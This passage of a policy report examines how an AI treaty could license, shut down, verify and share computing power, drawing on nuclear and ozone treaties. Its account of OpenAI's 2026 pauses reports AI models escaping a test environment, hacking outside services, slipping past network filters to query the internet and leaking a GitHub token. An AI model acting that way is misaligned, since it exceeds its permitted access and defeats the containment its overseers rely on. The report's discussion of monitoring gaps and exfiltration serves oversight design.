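Petrie does not specify who the authoriser should be, but recommends that signing require several independent parties to cooperate. A treaty could give each of five states a key and require three signatures for every renewal. Three states could then renew even if the other two refused, but if three refused, the chips would stop when their allowance ran out.

If *n* states hold keys and *k* of them must sign, then *n* − *k* + 1 refusals stop the chips. A lost key has the same effect as a refusal, except that the state that lost it cannot later decide to sign.

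| Signatures needed | Refusals or lost keys that stop the chips | Stolen keys that let a thief issue licences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 |

Requiring more signatures makes a stolen key less useful but increases the risk of an accidental or hostile shutdown. Backups would protect against loss, and Petrie recommends keeping encrypted copies in several countries, but each extra copy could also be stolen. If an attacker destroyed all the keys and backups, the chips would be permanently useless.

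Coercion may be harder to prevent than theft. Three allied states could threaten to stop a rival's data centres during a trade dispute, or actually stop them at the start of a war. They could do this without harming themselves if each party's chips had separate licences. A common licence for all parties' chips would discourage such threats, because a state that refused to renew it would stop its own chips too. But then one suspicious site could halt everyone's work. A treaty might instead limit the reasons for refusal and require a reduced allowance, perhaps a tenth of the normal amount, while the parties argue about the rest.

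What happens when members disagree matters as much as the number of votes required. On MIRI's two-member council, if the United States and China both had to agree to stop a data centre, either could protect its own by voting no, but if both had to agree to renew licences, either could stop every chip in the system. The clause on verified non-operation puts the burden of proof on the host. This gives the host a good reason to keep the meters working, but it also gives a hostile inspector a reason to say he is not satisfied. The treaty would have to define what satisfies the inspector, using tests that he cannot arbitrarily declare failed.

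In the draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, no single member of the fifteen-member council can veto a decision. The council seeks consensus on important matters and votes if it has not reached one after 24 hours. Ten members make a quorum, and a majority of those present and voting decides, so six states could sometimes bind all fifteen. Although 24 hours is a short time for diplomatic talks, the specimen site could reach MIRI's training limit three times in that period.

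### A shutdown step by step

For the specimen site, a complete procedure might be:

1. An event listed in the treaty triggers the process. The operator might lose control of a model, inspectors might confirm a forbidden run or lose the ability to check the chips, or a government might volunteer to pause.
2. In an emergency, the operator orders the shutdown at once and tells the treaty body afterwards. In other cases the council decides.
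3. The operator closes the four main network links before announcing anything to staff or customers. One slow, metered link stays open for essential services.
4. The operator has one hour to save its work on storage inside the building, which inspectors then seal.
5. Essential users, such as hospitals, move to another site or to a small group of chips that the parties approved in advance.
6. Technicians open the 20 isolation switches one at a time, three minutes apart, after warning the electricity grid. Cooling pumps, fire alarms and lights stay on.
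7. Inspectors lock and seal the switches, read the meters and check the chips against the register.
8. Cameras and meters continue to send readings, and inspectors make unannounced visits.
9. The treaty body approves a restart when the operator has met written conditions. The operator then reconnects one hall and runs tests before reconnecting the others.

The network must close first because a thief or a dishonest operator could use it to copy out a model quickly. Together the four links carry 400 gigabits per second, enough to copy a two-terabyte model in 40 seconds. A 10-megabit-per-second link, which is fast enough for text, would take more than 18 days.

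During the hour allowed for saving work, the site could perform another 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about a seventh of MIRI's limit. Developers already save copies of their models during training, so the treaty could require them to do so every hour and then allow only a few minutes' notice before a shutdown.

Scher and Thiergart describe a way to keep essential services running. Inspectors could leave the fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips in place but severely restrict the data entering or leaving the group. The chips could still answer questions in text but could not efficiently join a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would require physical access and only minor changes to existing equipment, with no inspection of code. An isolated group of 128 H100s would need about seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would have to limit the number of groups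 and visit often enough to make sure nobody had connected them.

If an operator needed foreign permission to restart after every voluntary stop, it would hesitate to stop when something looked wrong. The treaty could instead let it restart after a short emergency stop once it had filed a report, and require approval only when the council had ordered the shutdown or inspectors could not verify the site.

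False alarms would be common if a single automatic detector could shut down a site. Suppose the treaty covers 500 data centres, and each has a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm each day. A mistaken shutdown would happen every two days on average. If the treaty required two independent detectors to agree, and each had the same error rate, mistakes would fall to about one every five and a half years. However, more real violations would be missed. If each detector caught 90 percent of them, both would catch only 81 percent.

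Requiring a human decision can prevent some shutdowns caused by false alarms, but it takes longer than an automatic shutdown, a trade-off Infobae describes in its account of a late stop at OpenAI. A reasonable compromise would be to let a single detector disconnect the site from outside networks automatically, which is easy to reverse, and require human confirmation before anyone cuts the power.

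### Showing that the machines are off

A closed data centre may still use a lot of electricity. The example site has 20 megawatts of cooling and other equipment, some of which must stay on to protect the building. If another government knew only that the site's total consumption had dropped from 100 megawatts to 2, it could not rule out continued computing. At Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents, 2 megawatts could power about 2,000 H100-equivalents, which could reach MIRI's training limit in about 15 days.

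Separate meters would largely solve this problem. The feeds to the computing halls should carry no power, and all 2 megawatts should appear on the feed for pumps, lights and offices. Inspectors would also have to trace the cables to check that none ran from the office supply to the servers.

Even a separate meter can be misleading when the load is near zero. A meter accurate to within 1 percent of an 80-megawatt load could miss 0.8 megawatts, enough for 400 of the site's chips. Inspectors could install a more sensitive meter for use during shutdowns. A switch with a visible gap, locked open under a seal, is even simpler evidence that the power is off.

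No single reading is sufficient, but each covers some of the others' weaknesses:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate power meters | No electricity reaches the computing halls | A hidden cable, battery or generator |
| Heat sensors and thermal images | The halls have cooled and large chillers have stopped | A few chips in a big building |
| Seals on switches and racks | Nobody has reconnected or opened them | Another route around the seal |
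| Cameras | Who went near the switches, and what they did | Anything outside the picture |
| Network meters | No data enters or leaves | Training that stays inside the building |
| Inventory | The chips are still there | Use between inspections, if seals and meters fail |

Other governments could use satellites to check part of a shutdown without trusting anything in the building. They could see a large site's cooling equipment stop, but they would struggle to detect a remaining load of 2 megawatts, which is in the range that the satellite test described earlier missed.

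Shutting down a data centre makes its chips harder to inventory, because a chip without power cannot sign a message to prove its identity or respond to location checks that measure signal delay. Inspectors would have to read serial numbers by eye, rely on seals, and switch on a few randomly chosen servers under supervision. Otherwise an operator could pass off fake chips as real ones.

If a data centre is shut down by letting its chips' licences expire, the chips may still have electricity, so the meters may not read zero. The authorisers know that they have issued no new licences, but they can be sure that the chips have stopped only if they trust the security blocks. For the first few years, a careful inspector would want to see the power off as well.

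Even a short gap in monitoring would be a problem. If the cameras at the specimen site failed for a day and an inspector then found a broken seal, the operator could have performed 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP during that day. The meters should therefore have their own batteries and memory, and the treaty should specify how long a gap can last before inspectors may enter.

### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

In August and September 2026, OpenAI announced pauses in some of its work. There is no public evidence that anyone outside the company verified either pause.

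The August announcement followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment. They hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. The pause applied to OpenAI's latest models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

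Inspectors could have learned very little about a pause like this from power readings taken outside the data centre, because OpenAI had stopped only certain jobs and could use the same chips for others. To verify the pause, they would have needed to know which jobs were running, and finding that out is the hardest problem in the treaty.

The August announcement also set a rule for emergencies. If the monitoring system found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it would alert staff, who were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

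An incident on 20 September tested the rule. A model in training, which was supposed to have no access to the live internet, found a gap in the network filters and used it to question a public chatbot. According to OpenAI's report, as cited by Infobae, the first outside answer arrived at 9:50, the system raised its highest alert 12 minutes later, and a reviewer saw the alert at 10:05. The automatic stop failed, and staff were unsure whether they should end the run. They stopped it by hand at 12:34, about two hours later than the 30-minute rule implied.

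The consequences seem to have been small. The model's test question was about the capital of France, and it then sent 18 more questions. But OpenAI is a single company with one chain of command and had a written rule, and it still took two and a half hours from the time a person saw the alert. A treaty body that had to call several governments would probably be slower, which is another reason to leave emergency stops to operators.

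On 25 September, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and run more security tests. It would not resume training the model involved, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that it planned a new run instead.

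An inspector would have had trouble applying that wording. It does not specify which models are the "most capable" or which chips they used, and "tool-use" could cover many things. Infobae's Spanish translation of a post by Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparedness work, describes a pause on all use of those models, which is broader than the report's wording.

OpenAI said on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October after its September pause (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). A treaty would require notice before a restart so that inspectors could be there.

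Even the length of the pause is unclear. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's figure of 11 days, which counts from the incident on 20 September. But OpenAI's report says it stopped the affected run first and decided on the wider pause afterwards. The wider pause lasted only six days if counted from the public announcement.

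OpenAI chose the conditions for restarting and decided that it had met them. Before it resumed, it had AI agents attack its research systems. The agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses they used, but other developers and governments have to take its word that the fixes work. The tests may well have been thorough, and the company deserves some credit for publishing unflattering results.

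Outside researchers had some access to OpenAI that summer. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, each sent one person to examine its monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times reports that they could speak to some technical staff and see internal code and documents, using devices that never left the premises. Their task was to assess the system as it stood on and before 21 July, so they did not check the pause. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary that the company had the right to redact. The two groups said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

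OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, after both pauses had ended. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promised in September. Assessors with employee-level access could have checked job records during a pause. To confirm a pause to a foreign government, they would also need a list of the chips involved, the right to see every job on those chips, and permission to report their findings without the company's approval.

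### What a shutdown cannot reach

Shutting down a data centre does not delete copies of models that people have already taken out of it. A model with a trillion parameters fits on a single hard drive. If compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would fit in the memory of one server with eight H100s. MIRI's threshold is 16 H100s, so the owner could legally run the model on that server outside any monitored facility. Many people could do the same with models that developers have published.

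A company could also continue its work on rented chips in another country, since its engineers would still have their knowledge and probably copies of the code. If that country had joined the treaty, inspectors could look for the work there, but they would first have to know that it had moved.

Undeclared capacity becomes more valuable during a general shutdown. Suppose two rival countries each have a million declared H100-equivalents, and one has hidden another 10,000. While the declared chips are running, the hidden ones give it a 1 percent advantage. If both countries switch off their declared chips, the country with the hidden chips has the only large cluster still running. Each government would therefore want a thorough search for hidden sites before agreeing to a long halt, and might refuse to agree if the search was inconclusive.

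An AI agent can also leave data or accounts on other people's computers. TechSpot reports that one of OpenAI's internal models published a researcher's GitHub token in a public repository. Such a token gives access to an account on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Cutting the power to the model would not have removed the token, and someone had to cancel it. After a larger escape, staff might have to find and close accounts at many companies unfamiliar with the treaty.

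## How could countries share access to computing power?

A treaty on AI infrastructure would require work even from a country with few AI chips. Its government would have to admit inspectors, check its ports for smuggled chips and refuse to host another country's hidden data centre. It might see little reason to do this, because it would benefit from restraint by the United States and China whether or not it joined. Promising computing power to members would give it a reason to join.

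Demand for such a promise should be strong. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), written with the consultants Bain & Company, describes self-sufficiency as unrealistic for most economies because AI infrastructure is so large, complex and concentrated. A single training centre may need 200 acres of land and more power than many grids can supply.

### The bargain in Article IV

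The NPT is the best-known attempt to trade access for restraint. Article IV recognises countries' "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy if they keep their promises about weapons. It also commits the parties to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information", with attention to the needs of developing regions.

Governments have argued ever since about whether suppliers have kept their side of the bargain. In the suppliers' favour, the IAEA helps about 150 countries use nuclear techniques in fields such as cancer treatment and farming, though this help depends largely on voluntary contributions. Some countries have also gained a great deal from nuclear trade. The United Arab Emirates gave up uranium enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States, bought four South Korean reactors, and now gets about a quarter of its electricity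 from them.

The complaints are mostly about enrichment and reprocessing, which can produce material for bombs as well as fuel. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and restricted sales of this technology, even to countries that had joined the NPT. Iran says that Article IV gives it a right to enrich, while American governments have generally replied that no such right appears in the article. In 2008 the group exempted India, which had never joined the NPT, from its main trade restrictions. That gave countries that had accepted full inspections a fair reason to question what they had gained by accepting them.

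On balance, the suppliers kept the bargain for ordinary nuclear technology and withheld the most sensitive kind. Both sides can defend their reading because Article IV has no quantities, prices or delivery dates. An AI treaty could avoid some of this dispute by stating how many chip-hours each country will receive, on what kind of chip, and what conduct would end the supply.

The treaty would also have to specify whether countries receive chips or only the use of them. Power reactors run on fuel that is far from weapons grade, so a supplier can sell a reactor without selling an enrichment plant. But there is no equivalent grade of AI chip that is suited only to peaceful uses. The arrangements below therefore differ mainly in how much of the equipment the recipient controls.

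| Model | Who pays | Who decides | Who controls the equipment | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC | The EU and host countries, about half each for the largest machines | A governing board, with votes on purchases tied to contributions | The host's computing centre | By giving notice |
| CERN | Members, according to national income | A council with one vote per member | The laboratory's staff | By giving notice |
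| ITER | The EU pays about 45 percent and six others about 9 percent each | A council of the seven members | The organisation's staff, on a French site | After ten years, but it still owes its share of construction, and the host cannot leave |
| IAEA fuel bank | Donors paid to set it up, and buyers pay market prices | The IAEA's director-general, under fixed criteria | The IAEA, on a site in Kazakhstan | Buyers are not members |
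| Urenco | Its British, Dutch and German owners | The company on business, three governments on sensitive technology | The company, with the centrifuge design kept secret | Owners need government consent to sell |

### Time on pooled public machines

EuroHPC is a joint body of the European Union and more than 30 countries that buys supercomputers for public use. Its members divide the computing time roughly in proportion to what they paid. JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, cost about €500 million and has around 24,000 Nvidia chips that are each about as fast as an H100. JUPITER, LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and MareNostrum 5 in Spain together gave EuroHPC roughly 38,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on the makers' peak figures, which is well under half of the specimen site's 100,000. France's Alice Recoque supercomputer was due to enter production in 2026, according to the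 World Economic Forum.

By October 2025, EuroHPC had also chosen 19 "AI factories", which combine a supercomputer with staff who help researchers and companies use it. Start-ups and other small firms can get free computing time for research and innovation. Under the 2025 rules, a newcomer could request up to 5,000 chip-hours for a trial, or up to 50,000 through a fast procedure, while larger projects needed a fuller expert review.

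An allocation of 50,000 chip-hours on H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed provides about 7 × 10²² FLOP. That is less than a tenth of the training limit that Scher and colleagues propose, so a treaty could hand out many allocations of this size with light supervision. Sharing could also start quickly, because governments can pledge hours on machines they already own.

However, the host's staff control the accounts and can close one in minutes. EuroHPC members accept this because they share courts and much else. A poorer country relying on a rival's machines would want a rule that lets the host suspend a user only for listed reasons and gives the user a quick appeal to someone outside the host government.

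### A jointly owned laboratory

Under several proposals, governments would go beyond sharing computing time and build one international AI laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI". CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has operated since 1954. Its richer members pay more, but each member has one vote. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results.

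The comparison with CERN is awkward when it comes to publication. CERN can let physicists from any country read its papers because nobody can build a weapon from a measurement of the Higgs boson. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, a highly secure body that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would share the benefits, but it would have to keep its models secret, even from most of the governments paying for them.

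The proposal would remove the reason for a race among its members, since none would have a separate project. But if the only laboratory failed in security or judgement, there would be no competitor to check it. Members would also argue over who got to use the laboratory's models first.

ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, shows that rivals can build something together. Its members are China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, and all have stayed through several diplomatic crises. Members contribute mostly by making components, so that each country's industry learns from the work, but dividing the manufacturing this way has made the reactor hard to assemble. Governments once expected it to start in 2016, and the current plan is to begin research in 2034. A joint AI laboratory would do better to collect cash from its members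 and buy complete servers, because its chips would be obsolete if it opened 18 years late.

Even a scientific laboratory can exclude a country for political reasons. CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine, although Russia was never a full member. An AI treaty would need to specify in advance whether a party could lose its computing time for breaking an international rule outside the treaty.

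### A reserve for countries that lose their supply

A country that rents computing power from abroad may mainly fear that the provider will cut it off. The IAEA's fuel bank addresses the same fear among owners of nuclear power stations. The bank holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a metals plant in eastern Kazakhstan, about enough to fill one large reactor. The Nuclear Threat Initiative gave $50 million to start it, on condition that governments added more, and the total reached $150 million. The uranium arrived in late 2019.

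A buyer must show that it has lost its normal supply and cannot replace it on the market. It must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and no unresolved inspection problems. If the buyer meets these criteria, the director-general can approve the sale without a vote by other governments. Buyers pay in advance and do not have to give up the right to enrich uranium themselves. No country is known to have used the bank, which may mean that the bank reassures people or that the market has worked.

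The same $150 million would buy 5,000 H100s at $30,000 each, not counting the building or electricity. Stored chips, unlike stored uranium, would soon be out of date, so a computing reserve should consist of running machines. Providers in several countries could each pledge some capacity, use it for low-priority work, and free it when the treaty body asked. If five providers pledged 2,000 H100-equivalents each and one of them had caused the emergency, the other four could still supply 8,000.

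The reserve should include openly published models and the software to run them as well as chips, because a customer such as a hospital that had built its systems around a company's model would have to obtain that model or adapt to another. The larger weakness is that most of the reserve would probably run on American chips, and American export rules can still apply to those chips abroad. The reserve could protect a country from an American cut-off only if the United States had agreed in the treaty not to block it.

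### Shared plants with closed technology

Urenco uses centrifuges to enrich uranium for power stations. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up the partnership under the Treaty of Almelo in 1970. The British and Dutch governments now each own a third, and two German utilities own the rest. The company makes the commercial decisions, but a committee of the three governments must agree unanimously on matters such as transfers of centrifuge technology.

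Urenco has expanded beyond its founding countries without giving away its designs. Its plant in New Mexico and the French company Orano's plant in southern France use centrifuges on a "black box" basis, meaning the operators get working machines but not the knowledge to make them. Members of an AI facility could similarly own the building and share the computing time, while the chip designs and any frontier models stayed closed. Most countries already buy Nvidia's chips on these terms in effect, but without an ownership share or a vote.

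The security of a black box depends on the people who work near it. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, copied centrifuge designs and took them home. Pakistan used them in its bomb programme, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A frontier model would be easier to steal, because the thief would get a finished product and would not need a factory to build it.

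Owning a share of a facility may also fail to secure access to it during a political dispute. In the 1970s Iran acquired an indirect 10 percent stake in Eurodif, a French-led uranium enrichment company, and lent $1 billion towards its plant. After the 1979 revolution the two sides disputed payments and deliveries, and Iran never received enriched uranium from Eurodif. Iranian officials have since cited this as a reason to enrich uranium at home. A country that paid for a shared data centre and then lost access might likewise build one that it alone controlled. The treaty could reduce that risk by requiring members to refund any partner they excluded.

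### One country's computers on another's soil

A country that prefers to own its computers but lacks the electricity to run them at home could place them in a "digital embassy", a data centre abroad where the host agrees to limit its own legal powers. The World Economic Forum presents this as one way to extend a country's AI infrastructure beyond its borders, and has published a framework for such agreements. The Forum regards trust as the central problem.

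Without an agreement, the host country's police and courts normally have the same authority over a foreign government's rented servers as over any others. Calling the building an embassy does not change that, because diplomatic law was written for missions and their archives, and a commercial data centre is not clearly either. Estonia and Luxembourg addressed this uncertainty in a 2017 treaty. Estonia keeps copies of important government records in a Luxembourg data centre, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's part of it without permission. But the arrangement protects backups, and nobody has tested it on a large AI cluster.

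Governments other than the host's could also interfere. If an American company operates the servers, American courts can order it to produce data it stores abroad, under the CLOUD Act of 2018. If the chips are subject to American export rules, the American government can also restrict who uses them. An agreement between the guest and the host doesn't bind the operator's government or the chip supplier's, so a complete arrangement would need those governments to sign as well.

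Immunity would also hinder inspections, because a host that could not enter the site could not let inspectors in. Two friendly governments could then use a digital embassy to hide chips from inspectors. The guest and the host should therefore both consent to inspections before the site opens, and one of them must take responsibility for declaring the site. Their agreement should also specify who may cut the power and how long the guest has to copy its data if the host ends the arrangement.

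### Dividing a pool of 50,000

An example shows how much the rules matter. Suppose the parties create a pool of computing power equal to 50,000 H100 chips. Four richer members pay 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the cost, and twenty poorer members pay nothing. The treaty reserves 70 percent of the pool for the contributors, split in proportion to their payments, 20 percent for the poorer members, split equally, and 10 percent for safety research. Some members then propose to change these shares.

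| Division | Contributors | Poorer members | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original treaty | 35,000, from 3,500 to 14,000 each | 10,000, or 500 each | 5,000 |
| Contributors' proposal | 42,500, from 4,250 to 17,000 each | 5,000, or 250 each | 2,500 |
| Equal shares for all 24 members | 7,500, or 1,875 each | 37,500, or 1,875 each | 5,000 |

At $30,000 per H100, the chips alone cost $1.5 billion. The largest contributor pays $600 million of this, enough to buy 20,000 chips of its own. Under the original division it can use 14,000, so it gives up 6,000 chips, worth $180 million, in exchange for the other members' cooperation and the research.

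If every member votes for the largest share it can get, the voting rule settles the outcome:

- **Votes in proportion to payment.** The contributors' proposal passes, and each poorer member's share is halved.
- **One vote per member.** Equal shares win by 20 votes to 4.
- **A majority of both members and money.** Each group can block the other, so the original division stands.

The third rule works only if the treaty sets a default division of computing power. Otherwise, the machines could sit idle while the members argue.

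Contributors might leave over equal shares when the chips next needed replacing. If the largest withdrew its 40 percent, the pool would shrink to 30,000 chips. After the tenth for research, each of the remaining 23 members would get 1,174, more than twice the 500 that a poorer member started with. Each share would be 614 if the two largest contributors left, and would fall below 500 only if the three largest left, which would reduce it to 214. One contributor's threat to leave would therefore not be enough to make the poorer majority give up equal shares.

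None of these rules gives safety research a vote, and every member would gain by taking the chips reserved for it. The treaty's articles should therefore set its 10 percent share, because changing the articles would require ratification.

### What Washington and Beijing offer

In late 2026, the United States is promoting AI exports while placing tighter conditions on them. In April, the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to assemble complete AI packages for foreign buyers, made up of hardware, data tools, models, security and applications. The agency announced in July that it had received 78 applications (International Trade Administration, 2026), and the Commerce Department selected 33 groups in November.

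Those groups get help with marketing, export licences and federal finance. *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*, in Free Press Journal, reports that selection does not bring them a contract and that a second route, for groups formed around a particular deal, was to open on 30 November. The programme offers access on commercial terms, and the seller can choose its customers. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the government should use the programme as a tool of foreign policy and not merely approve deals that companies would have made anyway. A treaty would go further than either approach by giving qualifying countries a claim to supply.

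The new limits concern remote access, meaning the use of chips over a network without owning them. An American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The same applies if a foreign data centre takes on such customers later. Ordinary recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt. Data centres that already had these customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027.

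The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an American measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that this equals about 750 H100s. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, that many chips would take about 39 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and more than a year to reach 10²⁵. In the pool described above, a Chinese contributor with 14,000 H100-equivalents of American hardware would have nearly 19 times the threshold amount, so the pool could not serve that contributor's companies without the US government's permission.

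The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because someone might divert them. There is an exception for American companies that file reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations. A chip register would need the help of customs officers in these countries. Washington currently secures their help by threatening their supply of chips, but a treaty could also reward them for it.

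American officials may have to defend the rule in court. The same agency used to advise that selling computing time was outside its export rules, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the agency had also supported a bill to extend its powers, which suggests it thought it needed the legislation. The House of Representatives passed that bill in January, but by 22 November it had not become law, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026).

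On 20 November President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, and said he would stop a project in Finland. He acknowledged that he had not yet told his own officials, and gave no rate, date or list of companies, according to *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026). Even as a threat, it shows how quickly a host country's plans could change. The campus planned for Abu Dhabi alone would draw five gigawatts and cost more than $30 billion. *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (The National, 2026) quotes Chiara Spina of Insead business school, who thinks the Emirates could compete by building exceptionally safe data centres. If she is right, some hosts might welcome inspections as a way to attract customers.

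China's offers are broader and less specific. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. At a business summit in Shenzhen on 18 November 2026, President Xi Jinping called on Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). American export controls limit how many advanced chips China can spare, but its companies publish powerful models that others can run on their own machines, so China can already help countries that have chips but no models of their own.

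The United States also allows some chip sales to China. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) permits licences for certain chips if shipments of each product to China and Macau are no more than half of that product's American sales, and if the buyer screens out unauthorised remote users. This resembles a treaty bargain in that it exchanges a limited supply of chips for a duty on the buyer, but the United States set both terms itself and can withdraw them.

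### Does sharing spread dangerous capabilities?

Nuclear history supports this objection. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. A government could likewise accept computing time for medical research and use it to develop cyberweapons. Even if the government never cheated, its engineers would learn how to train large models.

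The shares need not be large. In the example, a poorer member's 500 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 58 days. If all twenty such members combined their shares, they could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days.

Supporters of sharing reply that access can be supervised. A country that receives time on a declared machine must submit each job to the machine's operator, whereas a country that receives chips can use them as it likes once the inspectors leave. The operator can check who the customer is, limit the size of a project, count jobs from related customers together and stop a job that breaks the rules. Cloud companies will have to do some of this anyway. Under the American remote-access rule, a data centre's failure or refusal to disclose who owns its customers is a warning sign that the chip supplier must resolve before shipping, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets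 Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

If customers can take a finished model off the shared machines, nobody controls its later use. The treaty could let members take small models but require large ones to stay on the shared machines, where members could query them but not copy them. Operators would also need better ways to tell what a computing job is doing.

The risk added by sharing computing power depends on what the recipients would do without it. If a country would otherwise buy 500 chips of its own, supplying it through a monitored pool is safer. But if it would otherwise have no computing power, sharing gives it a new ability, however carefully the operator monitors its use. The pool should require members to declare the chips they already own, because they could otherwise do permitted work on the shared machines and free their own for work the pool doesn't permit.

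Recipients worry instead that an operator with the power to supervise their jobs could steal their work or stop harmless jobs for political reasons. Some of the inspection designs would help with this too, because they let an operator check a job without reading it. Until those designs are ready, early projects should probably be ones that need little secrecy, such as weather models, crop research and safety tests on published models.

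## Would governments join, and what would hold them to it?

A government joins a treaty if it expects to be better off inside than outside, and it keeps the rules for as long as that seems true. The other members can influence both decisions with the same tools, because they can deny a country that cheats anything they deny a country that stays out.

Good inspections reduce the penalty needed to deter cheating. Suppose cheating would bring a government a gain *G*, getting caught would cost it *L*, and the chance of getting caught is *p*. If inspectors catch the government before it benefits, cheating is worthwhile only if:

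(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*

A penalty worth a ninth of the gain is enough if the chance of detection is 90 percent, but it has to be worth four times the gain if the chance is 20 percent. If inspectors detect the violation only after the government has its gain, the penalty must exceed *G* ÷ *p*, which is 1.1 times the gain at 90 percent and five times at 20 percent. Late detection is a serious risk with AI, because a forbidden training run can finish in days or weeks. And a government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance would value *G* so highly that no trade penalty would deter it, so the other parties would have to stop it in time.

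### How the Montreal Protocol made staying out expensive

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires countries to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has joined. The treaty's limits on trade with non-members and its fund for poorer members probably helped.

Under Article 4, parties could not import the main controlled chemicals from non-parties after 1990, or export to them after 1993. They also stopped importing listed products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-party could escape these limits by showing it obeyed the same rules. A country that stayed out to take business from members would therefore lose them as customers.

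China and India refused to join at first, and many developing countries objected that richer ones had caused most of the damage. The original treaty already gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the parties added a fund to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, and donors promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Seven developing and seven developed countries run the fund, and a contested decision needs a majority of each group. The fund has since committed more than $4 billion.

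Nobody can say exactly how much the trade limits contributed, because phasing out CFCs also cost less than governments had feared. Affordable substitutes soon became available, some of them made by the same companies that had produced CFCs.

The parties used similar tools on members that fell behind. In 1995 Russia said it could not end production on time. The other parties restricted its exports of the chemicals and helped pay to close its factories. Russia stayed in the treaty and stopped production at the end of 2000, almost five years late.

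### Could chip supply play the same role?

An AI treaty could copy Article 4 closely. Parties would sell AI chips, high-bandwidth memory and chip-making machines only to each other and to outsiders that accepted the same inspections. They could also refuse to rent computing power to anyone else. A fund could pay for meters, seals and trained inspectors in poorer countries, in addition to any shared computing. Hardly any country can make advanced AI chips, so most would have a strong reason to join.

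However, losing the chip supply would hurt more slowly than a CFC embargo did, because chips work for years, while coolant leaks and has to be replaced. If the country in the earlier stock-taking example could not import its 82,000 chips, it would end the year with 281,000 instead of 363,000. That is 23 percent fewer, but still plenty for a large training run.

The threat is also weaker against China, which has its own chip industry. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, President Trump said on 20 November 2026 that he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling it none, but that China would then make its own. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the same day that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it built up its own industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If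 both are right, the United States has leverage now but will lose some of it each time it cuts off supply.

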